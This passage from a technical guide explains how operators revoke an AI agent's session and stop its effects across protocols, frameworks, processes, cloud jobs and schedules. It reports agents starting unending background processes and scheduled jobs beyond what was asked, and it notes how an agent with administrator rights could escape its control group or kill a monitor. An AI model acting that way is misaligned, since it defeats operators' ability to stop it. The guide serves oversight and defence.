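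Timeouts lead to the same uncertainty. The client should set a time limit for every request and cancel the request when the limit passes. It may restart the clock when the server reports progress, but it should still enforce a maximum so a faulty server cannot keep a call open forever by reporting progress.

The new version also removed sessions from the protocol, and it defines no message for cancelling everything a session has started, so the wrapper has to go through its ledger and cancel each call. In the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard that links code editors to coding agents, either side can cancel a single request, and a separate message cancels at the session level (*Request cancellation stabilized*, 2026). The receiver of a single cancellation can answer with a partial result or a standard "cancelled" error, which gives the sender more information than no reply would.

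### Applying the rules to the database update

Suppose the agent ran item A, the 60-second database update, through an MCP server over the web. At 14:00:00 the wrapper closes the response stream, and the server detects this almost at once. But the server has already passed the update command to the database and is waiting for the result, so it has to send the database a separate cancellation.

| What the MCP server does | What happens to the rows | What the wrapper hears |
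|---|---|---|
| Cancels the command, which runs as one transaction | The database rolls back and no row changes | Nothing |
| Cancels a job that commits in 1,000 batches | About a third of the changes remain | Nothing |
| Drops the request without telling the database | The update commits at 14:00:40 | Nothing |

The third case is easy to produce by accident. If the server runs its database library on a worker thread, the cancellation may end the task waiting for the thread but leave the thread running. The server's log could then record the request as cancelled 40 seconds before the update commits.

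Such a server should keep its database connection open until the original command returns. PostgreSQL, for example, takes a cancellation over a separate connection and sends no direct reply to it. If the cancellation works, the original command ends with an error on the original connection, and a server that has already closed that connection won't receive that error. The protocol gives the server no way to report the outcome to the wrapper, but the server can write it to a log for the operator.

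The ledger should show item A as "cancellation requested" until the database confirms that the command has ended, and then as "stopped". A simple test before anyone relies on the tool is to start a long update on a spare database, cancel it through the wrapper and check whether the command disappears from the database's list of running commands.

### Cancelling a long-running task

MCP has a separate mechanism for work that takes too long to wait for. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, an optional extension, lets a server answer a tool call with a task identifier instead of a result. The client then checks the task's status periodically. If the server had turned item A into a task, the agent's call would have returned within moments, and the update would have become a background job.

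To cancel a task, the client has to send a `tasks/cancel` request. Closing a stream does not cancel the task, and the extension forbids using the ordinary cancellation message for tasks. If `tasks/cancel` succeeds, the server must acknowledge it with an empty reply, but it does not have to stop the work. The task can stay in the *working* state afterwards and can still end as *completed*.

The client may stop tracking the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. That is reasonable for a client that no longer needs the result, but an operator who has revoked a session needs to keep checking the task's status. For item A, the wrapper could send the cancellation at 14:00:00, receive the acknowledgement a moment later, and learn at 14:00:40 that the update completed anyway. The wrapper has to make these checks under the operator's own authority.

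In the current extension, the state *cancelled* means that the request was cancelled before it completed, though the task may already have made changes. The earlier November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol required the receiver to mark a task as cancelled before replying, and to keep that mark even if the work finished. An operator who sees "cancelled" from a tool therefore needs to know which version the tool follows.

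The current extension also has no request for listing tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes guides to the protocol, explains that once MCP stopped keeping state between requests, tasks had no natural session to be bound to. The ledger therefore has to hold every task identifier, and the extension advises clients to save them in durable storage. If the connection breaks before the identifier reaches the client, its ledger row stays incomplete, as it does after a crash during launch. The operator can't complete the row from a task list, and has to look for the task's effects in the system behind the tool.

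### Delegating work to another agent

Companies can use Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that reached version 1.0 in 2026, to hand a whole task to another agent. An attempt to cancel that task may fail. Oracle's *A2A Protocol*, a guide to Oracle's implementation of version 1.0, shows the standard's `CancelTask` request returning an error when the task has already reached a final state. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for an interface from before version 1.0, adds the condition "if supported" and tells the caller to expect no further updates on a cancelled task. A lack of updates is again poor evidence that the task has stopped, because a task that keeps running after a cancellation request may also send none.

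The larger difficulty is that the caller cannot see what the other agent has started. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a link between independent, possibly opaque systems that cooperate without access to each other's internals. If the reporting agent belongs to a supplier, the company can cancel the report but not the search or query that the agent started to produce it. Whether those stop depends on how the supplier built its agent. A company that delegates work with serious effects should have the supplier commit to cancelling everything a task started when the task is cancelled, and then test that this happens.

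Cancelling one task also doesn't affect other agents that have already used its output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of containing a faulty agent. It notes that A2A cancels tasks one by one, while LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, interrupts the whole workflow or rolls it back to a saved point. In the paper's tests, these built-in controls either contained at most 33.3% of faults or preserved at most 16% of the work without redoing it.

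One of their tests used a smart home. A planning agent supplied a device schedule with a corrupted entry, and an assistant that read it then sent faulty commands to a lamp. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had begun serving users. Blocking the planner's output then stopped none of the 13 faulty lamp commands that followed. Stopping the assistant's whole team prevented all 13 but left users without answers. Their own system, which records what each agent has read and pauses only the agents that the bad data reached, also prevented all 13, and an unrelated automation agent kept working. But the bad entry had spread through the assistant's memory by the time of the alert, so the system could not keep the assistant answering users.

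These downstream agents act under their own valid authority, so a session can reach quiescence while its bad output still does harm elsewhere. In seven other workflows, the researchers counted 76 harmful effects that were still preventable when the alert came. Agents had already issued only one of them, so an operator who cancelled only the calls in progress would have missed the other 75. After a suspected compromise, the operator should therefore also find out who has read the session's output.

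### How six agent frameworks respond to a stop

Most agents run inside a framework, which supplies the functions for cancelling a run, limiting its time and pausing it for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these functions stop an agent's effects in six open-source frameworks, five for Python and one for JavaScript on Node.

Each test was a tiny workflow without a language model, so a model's choices could not affect the outcome. A tool added a line to a log at the point where a real tool would commit its effect. Khan defined what counted as a violation before running each test. For cancellation, a violation meant that the effect occurred after the caller saw the run as cancelled. Each test therefore had a yes-or-no result, and every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

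| Framework | Cancelled while a blocking tool ran on a worker thread | Cancelled while an async tool ran | Time limit passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Effect landed | Stopped cleanly | Effect landed after the timeout |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Effect landed | No result | Stopped cleanly |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Effect landed | Stopped cleanly | Effect landed after the timeout |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Effect landed | Stopped cleanly | Async tool stopped cleanly; framework refused to set a limit on a blocking tool |
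| CrewAI | Effect landed | No result | Caller had to wait past the limit, and the effect landed |
| LangGraph.js (Node) | Does not apply | Effect landed | Effect landed after the timeout |

All five Python frameworks let a blocking tool take effect after its run had been cancelled. Khan tried a purely async tool in three of them, and all three stopped it cleanly. The same logic failed on Node, where the cancellation signal was acknowledged but could not interrupt the pending operation. Whether a cancellation works can depend on the tool's language and how it was written, which an operator can't see from the cancel button.

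The timeout results differ because the frameworks handled time limits differently. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan imposed one from outside, and the tool's effect occurred after the caller had been told of the timeout. The OpenAI kit avoided this by not allowing a time limit on a tool it could not stop. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished. This does not prevent the effect, but an operator who waits for CrewAI's error knows that this piece of work is over, whereas an immediate error from LangGraph does not establish that.

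Khan ran the same kinds of test on Temporal. A step in a Temporal workflow can send *heartbeats*, regular messages reporting that it is still running. According to Temporal's documentation, a running step can detect a cancellation only through heartbeats. A blocking step without heartbeats committed its effect after the caller had received notice of the cancellation, while the same step with heartbeats detected the cancellation and committed nothing. A tool that spends 60 seconds inside one database call, like item A, cannot send heartbeats during the call unless another thread sends them. A step that overran its Temporal time limit also committed its effect after the caller had received notice of the timeout.

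### Pauses, repeats and reported incidents

An operator who is unsure about an agent may pause it for approval before deciding whether to revoke its session. Khan found that in all five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action (CrewAI asks only afterwards), the pause held up its own branch of the run while an action on a parallel branch went ahead. Rejecting the request could not prevent that action, because it had already happened. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 effects scheduled in the same step as the pause took place during it, while none of the 694 scheduled for later did.

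When live models chose the actions on three tasks written to make the fault possible, 215 of 1,200 LangGraph runs let an action through during the pause. The rate varied by model, from 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o to none of 300 for a DeepSeek model. On τ-bench, an independent set of customer-service tasks, models mostly took consequential actions one at a time, so the fault is probably rarer in ordinary use than on those three tasks.

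Resuming after a pause can also repeat work. Both versions of LangGraph restart a step from its beginning, so an effect that came before the pause happened twice. Temporal passed this test because it stores the results of finished steps and reuses them.

To see whether such failures occur outside the laboratory, Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 direct reports across three projects. Five concerned parallel approvals, six concerned repeated work, and only two concerned cancellation. One of those two described part of a LangGraph workflow that did not stop, and the other described a LlamaIndex handler that ran to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. None of the five approval reports describes an action that went through during a pause. Khan treats the 13 as a minimum and does not calculate a rate from them. People may well not report late effects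 they never noticed, but the reports are weak evidence of how often cancellation fails in practice.

### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small separate program that a tool must ask for permission just before each effect. The tool's wrapper submits the identifier of the run, a key for the effect and a note of whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then works through these checks:

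1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released an effect with this key for this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect, and the tool goes ahead.

SoundGate blocks a cancelled tool from sending email or writing rows even if the tool keeps computing on a worker thread, so the framework does not have to stop the thread. In Khan's tests, SoundGate blocked every violation found in the six frameworks. Its wrapper took 22 lines of Python and 42 of JavaScript.

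The gate adds little delay. In 20 customer-service episodes from τ-bench, it released all 20 legitimate writes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3. The episodes took around 37 seconds with or without it. Khan acknowledges that 20 episodes are too few to show that the gate never affects an agent's success rate. Khan also checked the gate's logic with formal methods and random tests, and fixed the two faults they exposed, one of which could release the same effect twice.

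All of this holds only if every effect passes through the gate. A single tool that a developer forgot to wrap can still act after a cancellation. Khan shows how to expose this mistake by having the operating system block all of a tool's network connections except the one to the gate, so that an unwrapped tool fails the first time it tries to reach anything else. Effects that travel through shared files or memory need further restrictions. If the gate is down, the wrapper has to refuse the action, or an outage would disable the protection.

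The gate also cannot stop an effect after releasing it, so the timing of the tool's approval request matters. If the tool for item A requests approval once, before it sends the update at 13:59:40, SoundGate releases the whole update, and a cancellation at 14:00:00 changes nothing. If the tool first spends most of the minute preparing the changes and requests approval just before it commits them, SoundGate refuses and no row changes. A tool that works in 1,000 batches could request approval before each one, with a separate key for each batch. That would add about a second to the update's one-minute running time and stop the update within roughly a tenth of a second of the cancellation, with a third of the rows already changed. In all three cases, a cancellation can still arrive between the gate's release and the database's commit, and only a check by the database could catch it.

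## Ending processes the agent started on a machine

Cancelling a tool call may end the command it started and leave that command's children running. Item B is a case of this. Suppose the agent ran a build script, and at 14:00:00 its processes, or running programs, form this tree:

```
agent
└── build script
    ├── compiler
    └── watcher (detached)
```

The watcher rebuilds the software whenever a source file changes and uploads the result to a test server. The build script detached the watcher so that it would keep running after the build finished.

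If the operator kills only the agent, the other three processes keep running. Linux gives the build script a new parent, usually process 1, which starts when the machine boots, and does the same for the watcher when the build script ends. Nobody can then find the watcher by following the process tree down from the agent. Closing a terminal window often ends the programs in it by sending them a hangup signal, but a detached process has no terminal, so it doesn't receive that signal. Windows also lets child processes outlive their parents.

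### Ways to stop a process tree

A *signal* is a standard message that the operating system delivers to a process, for example to end it. The methods below differ mainly in how they select the processes to stop.

| Method | What it reaches | What it misses | Does it stop the watcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal to one process | That process | All its descendants | Only if the operator finds the watcher and signals it directly |
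| Signal to a process group | Every process still in the group | Descendants that have moved to another group | No |
| Parent-death signal | A child that asked to receive one | That child's own children, unless they also asked | No |
| Control group with `cgroup.kill` | Every process in the group and in groups below it | Processes that someone moved out earlier | Yes |
| systemd service | The service's whole control group, by default | Processes in another service or group | Yes |
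| Container's process namespace | Every process in the namespace | Processes outside it | Yes |
| Windows job object | Every process in the job object | Processes that its settings let out | Yes, on Windows |

A child process normally starts in its parent's *process group*, so one signal to the group can end both a build script and the compiler it started. The usual way to detach a process on Linux is to call `setsid`, which puts it in a new group. A signal to the original group misses a watcher detached this way, and the watcher is the process most likely to keep running after the agent stops.

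A process can set a *parent-death signal*, which Linux sends to it when its parent ends. According to Linux man-pages' *PR_SET_PDEATHSIG(2const)*, the process's children do not inherit this setting. If the build script had set the signal, it would end with the agent, but the watcher would continue. The setting has no effect if the parent and any process that would adopt the child have already ended. The "parent" is the specific thread that started the process, so a framework that launches a tool from a worker thread can accidentally end the tool when that thread finishes.

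A *control group* is a set of processes that Linux tracks together. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) explains that a new process normally starts in its parent's control group. Detaching the watcher does not change its control group. Writing `1` to the group's `cgroup.kill` file kills every process in the group and in any group below it, including processes that start during the kill. An operator working from a list of process numbers could miss those new processes.

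Most Linux machines use systemd to start and supervise services, and it puts each service's processes in a control group. When an operator stops a service, systemd by default sends a termination signal to every process in the group, waits up to 90 seconds and kills any that remain. The setting `KillMode=process` limits this to the main process and would leave the watcher running. The operator should stop the service through systemd, because a service set to restart automatically may come back if someone kills its main process directly.

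A container usually has a *process namespace*, a separate numbering of processes in which its first process is number 1. When that process ends, Linux kills every other process in the namespace. The note *cgroup*, which accompanies a Linux kernel change, describes killing such a container with a single command aimed at its first process. This does not work if the container shares the host's process namespace.

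On Windows, the children of a process in a *job object* join the job automatically, unless its settings let them break away. The operator can terminate every process in the job at once. The wrapper can also set the job to end all its processes when the last open reference to it closes, so they end even if the wrapper crashes, as long as no other program holds a reference.

### Why the boundary must come first

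According to Heo, moving a process to another control group leaves its existing descendants where they were. If the operator creates a group at 14:00:00 and moves the agent into it, the watcher stays outside. The launcher therefore has to create the group and enter it before it becomes the agent:

```
mkdir /sys/fs/cgroup/session-81
echo $$ > /sys/fs/cgroup/session-81/cgroup.procs
exec run-agent
```

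The second line moves the launching shell into the group, and `exec` replaces that shell with the agent. At revocation, the operator writes to `session-81/cgroup.kill`. On a machine that systemd manages, it is safer to start the agent as a service and let systemd create the group.

The other boundaries have the same limitation. Linux fixes a process's PID namespace when it creates the process. Adding a running program to a Windows job object does not add the children it already has, so a launcher can create the agent suspended, add it to the object and then let it run.

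The launcher can also give each job in the ledger its own control group below the session's group. The operator can then stop only the build or kill the whole session.

The agent must not be able to leave the boundary. An ordinary user's process can move another process from one control group to another only if it can write to the `cgroup.procs` file of a group that contains both groups. An agent with administrator rights doesn't have this restriction and could move the watcher out before the operator acts.

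The agent should not have access to the kill file either. Xie (2026), in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, a proposed addition to the kernel's documentation, warns that anyone who can write to `cgroup.kill` can kill every process in the group, even if the usual rules on signals would not allow it. If a company put its monitoring program in the same group as the agent, the agent could use the file to kill that program.

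None of these boundaries covers work that an outside service starts at the agent's request. If the agent asks Docker to run a container, Docker starts it, so the container's processes are not the agent's descendants. Neither are the processes that the machine's scheduler starts when it runs a command the agent added. Each such container or scheduled command needs its own ledger row and stop method.

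### Asking a process to end or killing it

On Linux, the ledger's *request cancellation* policy corresponds to the SIGTERM signal, which a program can handle in its own way or ignore. *Stop at once* corresponds to SIGKILL, which ends the process without letting it do anything first. However, a process stuck in certain operations, such as a read from a disk that has stopped responding, may remain until the operation returns.

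Suppose the build script is running Git at 14:00:00. While Git updates its list of files, it keeps a file named `index.lock` in the repository to prevent other Git commands from changing the list. Git deletes this file and exits if it receives SIGTERM, but if it receives SIGKILL, the file remains, and later commands that need to change the list fail until someone deletes the file. Locks that the kernel holds are less of a problem because the kernel releases them once every process sharing the lock has ended.

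A half-written file can do more damage because there may be no error message. If the compiler has written 200 of 400 megabytes when SIGKILL arrives, the partial file may look like a finished program to whoever uses it next. Build tools can avoid this by writing under a temporary name and renaming the file when it is complete. An immediate kill then leaves a stray temporary file but keeps the old program intact.

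With systemd's default grace period, a watcher that ignores SIGTERM can keep uploading until 14:01:30. That delay is probably acceptable when a task ends routinely, but after a suspected compromise the operator should kill the group immediately and repair any locks and partial files afterwards.

An operator who has not yet decided whether to kill the processes can freeze their control group by writing `1` to `cgroup.freeze`. The processes stop where they are, and the operator can still kill them. Freezing can take a moment, so the operator should wait until the group's `cgroup.events` file shows `frozen 1`. A frozen process keeps its locks and open connections, and it resumes if anyone unfreezes the group, so the session has not reached quiescence.

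### Files and connections that are already open

If an operator removes the watcher's access to the source files, the watcher may still be able to use the files it already has open. Linux checks permission when a process opens a file and then gives the process a *file descriptor*, a number it uses for later reads and writes. On an ordinary local disk, Linux does not check the permissions again for each read or write.

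If the watcher opened a log for writing at 13:50 and the operator makes the log read-only at 14:00:00, the watcher can keep writing to it, though a new attempt to open it for writing would fail. Deleting the log does not stop the writes either, because deletion removes only the name. The data stays on disk, and the watcher can keep using it, until every descriptor for it has closed.

Many firewalls similarly let established network connections continue, so a new rule blocking the test server may stop the watcher's next connection but not the upload in progress. A database connection may also stay open after a password change if the database checks the password only at login.

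Ending the process closes its descriptors, but a child may have inherited copies, or the process may have passed them to another process. Xie points out that passing an open descriptor for `cgroup.kill` lets the recipient kill everything in the group. The operator therefore has to end every process that holds a copy.

Inherited descriptors can also make a finished command look unfinished. If the watcher inherits the build script's output channel, a wrapper that waits for that channel to close will keep waiting after the script has exited. The ledger would then show the call as in flight when only the watcher is still running.

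### Coding agents that left processes behind

Users of several coding agents have posted on the vendors' forums about leftover processes. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes, leaving orphaned high-CPU processes*, a user of the Cursor code editor found four test processes that had run for 19 to more than 25 hours, each using about 100% of a processor core. They matched commands from an earlier agent session and had kept running after the editor closed. The editor's terminal panel did not show them, and their original parent process had ended.

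Leftover processes can keep acting on files and the network. *Codex Windows App*, a report on OpenAI's forum, describes four processes that remained after the user chose Exit in OpenAI's coding app. One kept sending network traffic and another kept writing files. A second thread there, with the same title, reports that leftover processes prevented the app from reopening. The user suspected that the app detected these processes and treated them as a running copy of itself.

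Tools can outlast a conversation even when the editor stays open. According to *[Bug] All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, Google's Antigravity editor never ended the local tool servers it had started for a conversation. One of them used about 65 megabytes, so after a hundred conversations, copies of that server alone would use about 6.5 gigabytes.

The fault may lie in the software the agent runs in. A reply in *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal* suggests that if Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, exits properly in the computer's own terminal, the bug is in how Cursor's terminal manages processes. Cursor has had similar reports about its own programs. *Cursor-agent (cursor cli) continues to run after exiting* describes a worker process that kept running in a September 2025 version, and *Multiple background Cursor processes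 after closing the IDE* concerns sandbox processes in a build from August 2026.

These reports show that the failure occurs in ordinary use, but they don't show how often, and the vendors may have fixed some of the faults since. They concern users who closed a program, which is not always an instruction to stop the agent. For example, Anthropic's *agent view* documentation states that a session keeps running after the user closes the view they started it from.

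Agents can also start lasting processes that nobody asked for. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested agents with shell access for two weeks. One researcher asked an agent to write the time of its last check to a file and then monitor the file for staleness. The agent started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported "Setup Complete!" Neither script had a condition for ending. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, the agent warned that the processes would be hard to kill later, but it left both scripts running and offered to build a larger version.

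In another test, two agents relayed messages to each other for about an hour before ending their own scheduled relay jobs. One had also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Shapira and colleagues were looking for vulnerabilities, not measuring how common they are, and their setup did not follow the agent framework's security recommendations. They also found that agents rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to. The background scripts are more worrying for an operator because they came from a routine request.

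### Cleaning up by process number

Without a boundary, the operator has to find leftover processes by process ID and may kill the wrong ones, because Linux reuses the IDs of processes that have ended. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for a fault of this kind, in which Claude Code's background service could end a user's own processes, such as a remote login, when another user's process had reused an ID on the service's list.

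The tool that looks up process IDs can also be wrong. *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug* describes a faulty version of `pgrep` that returned every process on the machine when Claude Code called it to list its child processes. A cleanup program that trusted such a list could kill unrelated processes.

OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, has more safeguards for ending the Codex processes it starts. According to its documentation, it records the identities of each process and its parent before the process can begin work. After a crash, it considers only recorded processes whose original parent is gone, and checks their process numbers, start times and process groups before ending them. If a number has been reused for a different process, the start time will normally differ.

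### Checking for survivors

After the kill, the operator should first read the control group's `cgroup.events` file. The entry `populated 0` means no live process remains in the group or in any group below it. If processes do remain, `cgroup.procs` lists their process IDs, but only for one group, so the operator also has to read that file in each group below. Even if these checks find nothing, a process that left the group or one that Docker started may still be running.

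An administrator can find some of those processes through their network connections. On Linux, `ss -tunap` lists network sockets, including open ports, and the processes that hold them. If a process still has a connection to the test server at 14:05, the operator can trace it and check whether it belongs to the session. A container may have its own network namespace, in which case the operator has to run the command there too. The watcher may have no connection open between uploads, so the operator should repeat the check.

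Logs can show activity that both checks miss. The operator should look for files that changed after 14:00:00 and for new entries in the test server's log, going by the time of each event because some entries arrive late. The watcher writes nothing while the source files stay the same, so a lack of new entries is weak evidence that it has stopped. A better test is to change a source file and see whether a new build reaches the test server.

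## Stopping cloud jobs and scheduled tasks

Killing every process on the build machine does nothing to item C, because the cloud provider runs that job on its own machines. The job got there in four steps:

1. The wrapper asked the provider to start the job.
2. The provider checked that the caller had permission to start jobs.
3. The provider saved the job in its own queue and returned an identifier.
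4. One of the provider's machines took the job from the queue and ran it under a *service identity*, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person.

The provider checks the caller's permission only in step 2. After that, the job makes its requests as the service identity, and the provider does not check the session again. A disconnect looks the same to the provider whether the client crashed, finished or lost its authority.

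Ray spreads Python work across many machines. One user, Kelvinyu1117, noticed a mistake in some code and interrupted the notebook running it, but the worker machines kept running the tasks the notebook had already submitted.

Some client libraries link remote work to the program that started it. CoreWeave, a cloud company, offers a Python library that can clean up a remote sandbox when a block of code or a session ends. That cleanup depends on the client program, so it may not happen if someone kills the program outright. CoreWeave also tells users to keep the same credential for cleaning up sandboxes, so an operator who revokes the credential first may be unable to clean them up.

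On OpenAI's hosted agent service, deleting a session requests cleanup of its sandbox, but the deletion can return an error during setup or execution. OpenAI may delete a sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alive messages, but connected sandboxes receive those messages even between turns, so an operator can't count on an idle sandbox to expire.

### What a stop call promises

Most providers have a call for stopping a job, but the guarantees differ. The providers' documentation for four services gives these terms.

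| Service | What the stop call does | Does it reach child jobs? | Final states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Batch | `TerminateJob` ends a running job | Yes for the parts of an array job; no for jobs that the job submitted separately | SUCCEEDED, FAILED |
| AWS Step Functions | `StopExecution` stops a standard workflow | It tries to cancel jobs that the workflow is waiting for | SUCCEEDED, FAILED, TIMED_OUT, ABORTED |
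| Google Cloud long-running operations | `CancelOperation` starts a best-effort cancellation | Depends on the service behind the operation | Done, with a result or an error; error code 1 means cancelled |
| OpenAI background responses | The cancel call stops a response that the caller created in background mode | No guarantee for work that tool calls started elsewhere | completed, failed, cancelled, incomplete |

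AWS Batch, which runs programs in containers, also has a `CancelJob` call, and an operator in a hurry could easily pick it by mistake. It removes a job that has not started. If the job is already running, the call still returns success, but the job keeps running.

Step Functions runs a workflow as a series of steps, some of which start a job and wait for it to finish. The workflow's service identity needs permission to cancel such a job. If a step starts a job without waiting for it, stopping the workflow leaves the job running.

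Google Cloud uses long-running operations for slow requests such as creating a database. The `DeleteOperation` call is misleading because it signals that the caller no longer needs the result but does not cancel the work.

A cancel request can return "cancelled" before the work stops. Galtea, a platform for testing AI products, returns that state when the request succeeds, but its worker keeps handing out work until its next checkpoint and does not roll back work it has already handed out. If the job has already completed or failed, Galtea returns an error, which it describes as safe to ignore in a sample code comment. Someone who only wants to free up the machine can ignore the error, but an operator who has just revoked a session needs to find out what the finished job did.

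Slurm, which many research clusters use to schedule jobs, also takes time to stop one. Tel Aviv University's *Cancelling a Job*, a guide for users of its cluster, states that cancelling a running job stops it immediately and keeps any output written so far. According to CoreWeave's more detailed guide, Slurm first sends a signal that resumes any paused processes, then sends a request for the job to end, and then waits for a grace period. Cancelling a paused job can therefore set it running again briefly.

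CoreWeave's guide also warns that an experiment tracker may record a cancelled job as a crash. AWS Batch has no "cancelled" state, so a job that an operator stopped also shows as FAILED. `TerminateJob` requires a written reason, which AWS Batch keeps with the job, and the operator can include the session's identifier in it.

### Stopping item C

Suppose item C runs on AWS Batch. At 14:00:00 the operator calls `TerminateJob` under the operator's own credential, with the reason "session-81 revoked". AWS Batch signals the container to stop and usually kills it 30 seconds later if it is still running. At 14:00:40 the operator checks the job, finds the state FAILED with that reason, and marks the ledger row as stopped.

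If the state were SUCCEEDED, the job would have finished before the call took effect, and the operator would have to review everything it did. A FAILED job could still have made changes, since it had been running for half an hour.

The ledger's stop policy gave this job five minutes to shut itself down, but `TerminateJob` has no setting for the grace period. A job that needs five minutes must get an earlier stop request another way, such as through a flag it checks between batches. Whoever writes a stop policy should test that the provider can carry it out.

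If `job-412` had submitted a second job to AWS Batch, terminating `job-412` would leave the second job running. The operator can find the second job through the ledger's parent field. Stopping the parent first is better because it prevents the parent from submitting more jobs while the operator stops its children. Terminating item C doesn't withdraw its credential, which stays valid until 14:30.

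In an emergency, a call that stops everything at once may not cover the same jobs as the revoked session. Comfy's *Interrupt currently running jobs* describes a call that cancels every job in progress for the authenticated user. If two sessions share an account, the call would also stop the valid session's jobs. It would miss any job still waiting in the queue, which could start after the operator has turned to other work.

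### What happens to a schedule when its owner leaves

When a scheduled task is between runs, the operator has no job to cancel. marimo's *Notebook jobs*, which covers scheduled Python notebooks, describes a typical setup in which one server regularly checks the schedules and starts any jobs that are due.

Removing the person who created a schedule does not always stop it. Three services handle this case in three different ways.

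| Service | What happens when the owner is removed | What could start the job again |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | GitHub disables the schedule if the person who last changed its timing leaves the organization | Someone with write access changes the timing |
| Databricks | The removed user's jobs fail | Someone assigns the job to a valid user |
| Amazon EventBridge Scheduler | The schedule continues under the role it was set up with | Nothing needs to happen, because the job never stopped |

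GitHub's rule is the safest of the three for a revocation. On Databricks, a data-processing platform, an operator may see runs fail and conclude that the problem is gone, but the job can start running again if a colleague "repairs" it by giving it a new owner. EventBridge Scheduler starts each run under a *role*, a service identity named in the schedule, so deleting the creator's account doesn't stop the runs.

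Jobs can also become harder to trace when they no longer carry a user's identity. AWS's *User background sessions* describes how SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, can attach a user's identity to the jobs they start. If an administrator turns this feature off, existing jobs can continue, and new jobs run with a role's credentials, without the user's identity. An operator searching for one person's jobs could then miss the new ones.

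None of these rules helps much when an operator revokes an agent's session. An agent usually creates schedules through an employee's account or a shared service identity, and both remain valid after the session ends. For example, if the agent committed a GitHub schedule through the account of an employee who still works at the company, revoking the session does not disable the schedule.

### Why item D's schedule has to go first

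Item D, the 02:00 schedule, has no run in progress at 14:00:00, so the operator only has to delete the schedule. Stopping every running job would not remove it.

The order matters once a run is in progress. Suppose the schedule fires every ten minutes, each run takes fifteen, and the provider allows only one run at a time:

- At 02:00 the first run starts.
- At 02:10 the schedule fires again, and the provider puts the second run in a queue.
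- At 02:12 the operator stops the first run, which frees the place that the second run was waiting for.
- At 02:12:01 the second run starts.

Stopping the current run can start the next one if it is already queued. GitHub Actions does this when a workflow is limited to one run at a time. The operator can avoid this by deleting the schedule, then cancelling the queued run, and then stopping the current one. Deleting the schedule alone may not remove the queued run.

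Databricks' *w.jobs*, a reference for its Python library, lists a call that cancels all runs of a job, with a separate option for queued runs. According to Databricks, the call works asynchronously and does not prevent new runs from starting. If an operator doesn't pause the job's schedule first, the schedule may start new runs that also have to be cancelled.

Pausing a schedule is weaker than deleting it, because someone may turn it back on. Kubernetes counts runs that fall due during a pause as missed. If the schedule has no deadline for late starts, Kubernetes starts missed work as soon as someone resumes the schedule. marimo never makes up missed runs. If the operator needs the schedule as evidence, saving a copy of its settings and deleting the original is safer than pausing it.

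If the finance department takes over item D's invoices with its own schedule, the operator has to delete the old schedule before the new one starts, or customers may receive two invoices.

### Retries and triggers that recreate a stopped job

Cloud systems often restart jobs that stop unexpectedly, and they may treat an operator's stop as a failure. The operator therefore has to disable the restart rule before stopping the job.

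| What brings the job back | Example | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| A retry rule | Step Functions can submit a job again if someone terminates the one it was waiting for | Stop the workflow |
| A target number of copies | Amazon ECS replaces a stopped container to keep a service at its set size | Set the target to zero |
| A completion trigger | A GitHub workflow can start whenever another one ends, even if someone cancelled it | Disable the second workflow |
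| A message queue | Amazon SQS offers a message again if the worker that took it stops before deleting it | Remove the message or stop all workers from taking it |

How the operator stops a job can determine whether it runs again. AWS Batch does not retry a job terminated through `TerminateJob`. But if the operator shuts down the machine running the job, AWS Batch may treat this as a hardware failure and retry the job on another machine, provided the job's settings allow retries.

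Sometimes an operator can't cancel a job through the service that manages it and can only shut down the machine running it. Depot runs GitHub Actions jobs on its own machines, and its *Force-terminate GitHub Actions jobs* (2025) announced a button that shuts down the machine processing a job. Depot still prefers cancelling through GitHub and offers the button for when GitHub is unresponsive and the job is stuck. After using such a button, the operator should check that no other machine has picked up the job.

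A retry can also start a job after the problem that stopped it has been fixed. By default, EventBridge Scheduler can keep retrying a failed start for up to 24 hours. If the operator blocks item D's target at 01:55 and unblocks it at 09:00, a retry may then start the 02:00 job. Blocking the target therefore gives the operator time to delete the schedule, but the schedule still has to be deleted.

*Webhooks* are harder to find because they have no fixed schedule and may not fire for weeks. A webhook is a web request that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a customer placing an order. Each webhook an agent registers needs its own ledger row. Other people may rely on a webhook that existed before the session, so the operator should remove only the session's use of it.

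### What ml-intern does with its jobs

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, runs ml-intern, an agent that trains models by launching jobs on the platform's machines. In a May 2026 version, the code of the agent's main loop handles an interruption differently from a shutdown.

If a user interrupts ml-intern while it is running tools, the program does the following:

1. It cancels the local tool calls and marks them "cancelled" in the user interface.
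2. It kills the processes in the session's sandbox.
3. It sends a cancel request for each cloud job on the session's list of running jobs.
4. It logs a warning for each request that fails, then clears the list.

The user therefore sees "cancelled" before the program has sent the platform a request to stop the cloud jobs. The program also doesn't wait for the jobs to reach a final state, so it counts a job as stopped once the request succeeds.

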